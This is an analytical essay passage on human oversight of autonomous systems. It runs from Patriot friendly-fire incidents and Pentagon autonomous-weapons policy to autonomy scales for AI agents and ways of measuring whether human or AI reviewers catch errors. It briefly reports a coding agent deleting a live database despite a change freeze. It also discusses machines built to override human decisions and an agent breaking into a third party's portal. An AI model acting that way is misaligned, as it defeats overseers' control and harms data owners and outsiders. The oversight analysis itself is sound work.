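The Defense Science Board (2005) had itself investigated the Patriot's performance. It found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, that air-defence units shared too little information, and that the Patriot's operating methods did not suit the war. Those methods were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, so mistaking just one flight in 20,000 for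 a missile was enough to produce two false targets. American Patriots made only eleven engagements, so two mistakes amounted to an error rate of 18 percent.

The Board recommended more control by operators. The Army had gone further in a briefing, advising units to run the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But control is of limited use without better information. Iraqi missiles had a flight time of three to seven minutes, according to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The slides also included estimates that failing to fire could kill thousands of people and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a real ballistic missile is above about 1 percent. A crew that knew the system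 was wrong in two engagements out of eleven would therefore still fire, unless it had a way to tell which two were wrong.

Putting a person in charge also does not ensure that the person can do the job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied to air-defence crews the familiar warning that people who supervise automation lose awareness and skill. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the shootdowns to choices made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but training did not reflect this, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns to support its broader argument that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

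Hawley would keep automatic mode. Operators who insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of missiles, which is the danger of under-trust. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required specific authorisation for every Patriot shot, though a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. The cyber-response waiver concerns the same problem. Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

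Evidence from the Patriot suggests that much of the useful supervision has to happen before an emergency, when people choose the mode, train the crew and decide what the system may shoot at. The 2016 study acknowledged that people struggle to take over suddenly from automation, and proposed that machines be designed to explain their actions better. Its description of manual and automatic air defence does not mention the shootdowns. Hawley praised the Board's 2012 report and the Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons*, but thought that they and related publications played down how hard it is to prepare people for this work. He did not name the 2016 study, but his criticism also applies to it.

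### Catastrophic failures

When the 2016 study came out, Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy, said in the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth". He made this criticism in a single sentence and gave no supporting argument.

The Defense Science Board repeatedly warned of "high-regret" outcomes and assumed that something would eventually go wrong. It wanted independent red teams to attack each design as an enemy would, from the first concept onward. It also called for thousands of simulated scenarios and for testing to continue after a system entered service.

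These are ways of looking for failures, but Aftergood complained that the Board had not examined the failures themselves. The cyber-response plan refers to "acceptable levels of unintended consequences" without specifying a level. Elsewhere, the Board considered machines designed to take control from a person when they calculate that their decision would be better than the person's. It said that calling such a machine "out of control" would be "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". Such a design is hard to reconcile with the trust chapter, which requires that people be able to stop a machine. The Board did not discuss what would happen if the machine were mistaken.

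The Patriot also shows a limit of adversarial testing. Its 2003 failure resulted from a false missile track caused by radar interference, combined with an ambiguous order, rather than from enemy deception. A red team that considers only what an enemy might do could miss that combination, although broad simulation might catch it. Even then, someone has to act on the results. The Army had test evidence of misclassification before the war, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

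## Later use in weapons policy and in work on AI agents

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, a general Pentagon policy on weapons that can choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive was meant to make "unintended engagements", attacks on things nobody meant to attack, less likely and less damaging. The list of possible causes that FAS quoted from it at the time begins with human error and failures in how people and machines interact, and also includes coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking.

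### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what a person does about each target. Suppose the patrol drone carries a missile. As the Defense Science Board summarised the classes in 2016, they would work like this:

- In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and authorises the attack. The operator picks out the car, and the drone fires at that car.
- In a human-supervised autonomous weapon, the machine selects and attacks, but a person can intervene. The drone picks out the car and fires unless the operator stops it.
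- In an autonomous weapon, the machine selects and attacks without human intervention once someone has activated it. The drone may hunt along the road with nobody watching.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. A commander who decides which road the drone may search, how long it may search and what type of vehicle it may look for has exercised judgment, even if nobody looks at the car before the missile hits it. Whether that is enough depends on what officials consider appropriate.

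The Board's 2012 report became public about two months before the directive, but the timing is not evidence that the report shaped it. The task force had told the Pentagon to stop giving whole vehicles a single label, but the directive gives each weapon one of three labels. The label does less harm here than on a roadmap, because it covers only one function, choosing and attacking targets, and officials use it to decide how much scrutiny a weapon needs.

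The documented link runs from the directive to the Board. The 2016 study said that the directive did not forbid lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review of them. It equated semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and supervised ones with a human on the loop. The second pairing fits poorly with the previous page, where the study used "on the loop" for a person who lets a machine exceed its limits. The study also made an exception to human intervention for "time-critical attacks on platforms or installations" but did not explain what a supervisor could still do during one.

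The Board was interested in the directive largely because of public opinion. It thought that most military uses of autonomy were non-lethal and worried that fear of killer robots would spread to them. It conceded that official documents alone would not calm those fears. The Board repeated the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment but did not specify how much is appropriate, which is the hard part of the rule.

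### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January of that year. It has 24 pages, compared with 15 in the original. According to Breaking Defense, the additions include a set of ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and a working group to oversee the process. The new text imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing-technology program, called it "a clarification, not a major change". The department kept the rule on human judgment and also stressed that a weapon must have performed reliably "under realistic conditions".

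On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and its directives website has the 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing and cause friendly fire, and he asked about "targeting recommendations" from decision-support software as well as weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Both consider software alongside physical machines, as the 2016 study did, but Gallego's letter cites the directive and the memorandum, not the Board.

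Their concern reveals a gap in the three classes. If software proposes a building as a target and an officer approves it after a two-second glance, the weapon that hits the building would probably count as semi-autonomous, the class with the most human involvement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

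The Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, the bill would make the phrase harder for a defense secretary to remove, but it would not clarify it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the draft did not describe what such judgment would look like. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, and legislators might learn more from those reports than from the phrase.

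### Control and automation as separate dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, quotes the 2012 report's conclusion that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a basis for roadmaps. He also mentions the 2016 study for the opportunities and dangers it described. The task force objected to how planners used the scale. Shneiderman uses its conclusion to support a different objection, that a single scale from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control.

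He replaces the line with a square, in which one side measures automation and the other human control. A piano is high on control and low on automation, an airbag is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. His example of a machine high on both is a surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs while still deciding where to cut. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both in most complex tasks.

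The robot is a good example, but it avoids the trade-off because the surgeon and the machine have different functions. The trade-off remains for any single decision at a given moment. The patrol drone either waits for permission to follow the car or it doesn't, however its display is designed. The 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already accounted for this difference in function by rating deciding and acting separately. Shneiderman dismisses that model because he thinks its underlying goal is full automation. This is unfair, because the paper's procedure includes lowering the level of automation when the operator suffers.

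Shneiderman's treatment of weapons is also unsettled. He lists the Patriot shootdowns among the disasters of excessive autonomy, yet he groups defensive weapons with airbags, as machines that must act too fast for anyone to intervene. He adds that such machines need extensive testing and monitoring. He also differs from the Board's 2016 study, which wrote of human and machine "teammates". He insists that computers are not teammates and that designers who think they are will blur who is responsible.

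### Four scales for AI agents

Numbered levels have returned with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They follow one request through the levels, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

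1. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
2. As a collaborator, the user might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and can pause the work, but may have no way to take over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets a risk that needs permission.
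5. As an observer, the user can only watch.

The model and its tools are the same throughout. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from what the agent can do. Bradshaw and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 2013. Feng and colleagues' attention to the user's role also resembles that of the 2012 report, but any influence is undocumented.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes a single scale from 0 to 5 for systems that automate research. At level 1 a system does one bounded job, such as analysing data. At level 3 it chooses and runs its own experiments within a question that people have set, and at level 5 it finds important problems for itself. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk, because a level 5 system could still produce trivial or wrong results. Reporting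 them separately meets one of the Board's objections. But King also wants to use the scale to describe the field's progress, and the Board rejected a similar use of such scales in roadmaps.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) bases its levels of autonomy on four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works. An agent's level depends on its current task and setting. In one example, agents acting as a developer and a tester are at level 1 while they comment on a list of software requirements, and move to level 2 when they rank the requirements themselves. The 2012 task force had asked for this kind of flexibility, but Hasan and colleagues do not cite it.

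The four kinds of authority, each either granted or withheld, allow 16 combinations, but the five levels of their scale cover only four, since levels 0 and 1 both grant no authority. No level describes an agent that may split up its task but not start a new one. Listing that agent's permissions would describe it better than assigning it a level.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is the closest to the 2012 framework, though it does not cite the Board either. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action in each phase of software security work. An AI system may sort security alerts without supervision. It may block a suspicious connection by itself if the block expires automatically, but it needs approval to attack a live system in a test, and only people may change the specification. The maximum depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it,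 how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an enemy could manipulate the information behind the action.

Ghanem's three human roles also resemble the Board's echelons. An operator approves single actions, a supervisor sets limits and watches, and an accountable owner answers for the results. For urgent cases, Ghanem proposes that people approve a set of reversible actions in advance, much as in the Board's cyber-response project. The machine may not take an action outside the limits without waiting for approval, however urgent the action is.

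The rules are not fully consistent. Ghanem defines the level for such pre-approved actions as covering reversible ones, but the rule for assigning it also allows an urgent, irreversible action if there is an independent check. Wiping a server to stop a theft might qualify. The level should cover only reversible actions, as Ghanem's own example suggests. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes, and the data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot.

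| Proposal | One level for the whole system? | Can the division of work change during a task? | How it describes the human's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, chosen by the designer | People and agent can swap jobs at level 2, but the level stays | In detail, with examples |
| King | Yes | The scale makes no provision for it | Briefly, mostly as what people specify in advance |
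| Hasan and colleagues | No, each agent has a level for each task | Yes | In a few words per level |
| Ghanem | No, each kind of action has a ceiling | Yes, as the system moves between kinds of action | As three roles, with the time, skill and information they need |

### The case for a simple scale

Ghanem's scheme answers the Board's objections best, but it would be the hardest to fit on a label. A regulator has to write a threshold that companies, inspectors and courts will read the same way, and a buyer may look at a label for only a few seconds. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the levels of driving automation as proof that both regulation and industry practice can be based on a graduated scale. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles to help sort companies' agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose certificates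 in which an outside body would state an agent's level for other developers.

Directive 3000.09 also supports this case. Its three classes have remained in place since 2012, and officials can use them without a theory of human-machine teamwork. Simple scales work when a system's rating triggers a procedure, such as a review, and somebody then looks at the details.

Autonomy levels work less well as a measure of danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent that can send payments is more dangerous even if it asks before each one, because its user may stop reading the requests. A risk rating therefore has to record an agent's tools and access as well as its autonomy level. Shneiderman's complaint that the driving levels are misleading applies mainly when people treat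 the level as a full description of the car.

### What approval rates can measure

Every autonomy scale that includes a human approver assumes that the approver is paying attention. Counting approvals and interruptions can't show whether this is true, because a user who stops an agent once in a thousand actions may have an excellent agent or may not be paying attention. Ghanem's test compares how often people override a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. An operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. A company can also plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

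Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of an agent's actions afterwards will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who carefully examines 100 of them and spots 90 percent of the errors will find about two. For the prediction to hold in this case, a person approving every action would have to be so inattentive that they caught fewer than 9 percent of the errors. Approval also stops the errors it catches before they happen, so sampling makes most sense for actions that people can reverse.

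Often the reviewer is another AI model, which may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = (share of all outputs that are flawed and pass review) ÷ (share of outputs that are flawed × share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses)

If 10 percent of a model's programs contain a flaw and the reviewer misses 20 percent of planted flaws, 2 percent of the programs should get past the reviewer with a flaw. If 6 percent do, ρ is 3, and the reviewer is missing this model's flaws three times as often as planted ones. Ghanem also expects ρ to rise for human reviewers when they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. These are hypotheses, since the paper reports no new experiment.

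There is also evidence for leaving people out of some work. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that barred human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software. Finding a flaw harms nobody if the system works on a copy, so this result is weak evidence about agents that act on live systems.

### Harm to people who are not the user

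An AI agent can also harm people who have no part in supervising it. For example, an agent that a user sends to collect health statistics might break into the data portal of a health insurer in another country.

The agent is autonomy at rest in the 2016 study's terms, but as with planning software, that category doesn't indicate how much harm the agent could do. A robot that carries shelves around a fenced warehouse counts as autonomy in motion, yet it can do much less damage.

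The agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale would not help the insurer either. That scale describes the role of the user who gave the agent its task. The insurer, which is not the user, cannot approve or interrupt the action and may not know that there is anything to investigate. Ghanem's scheme addresses the problem more directly because it requires explicit permission for each live system that an agent probes or attacks, but this rule protects the system's owner only if the agent's developer enforces it.
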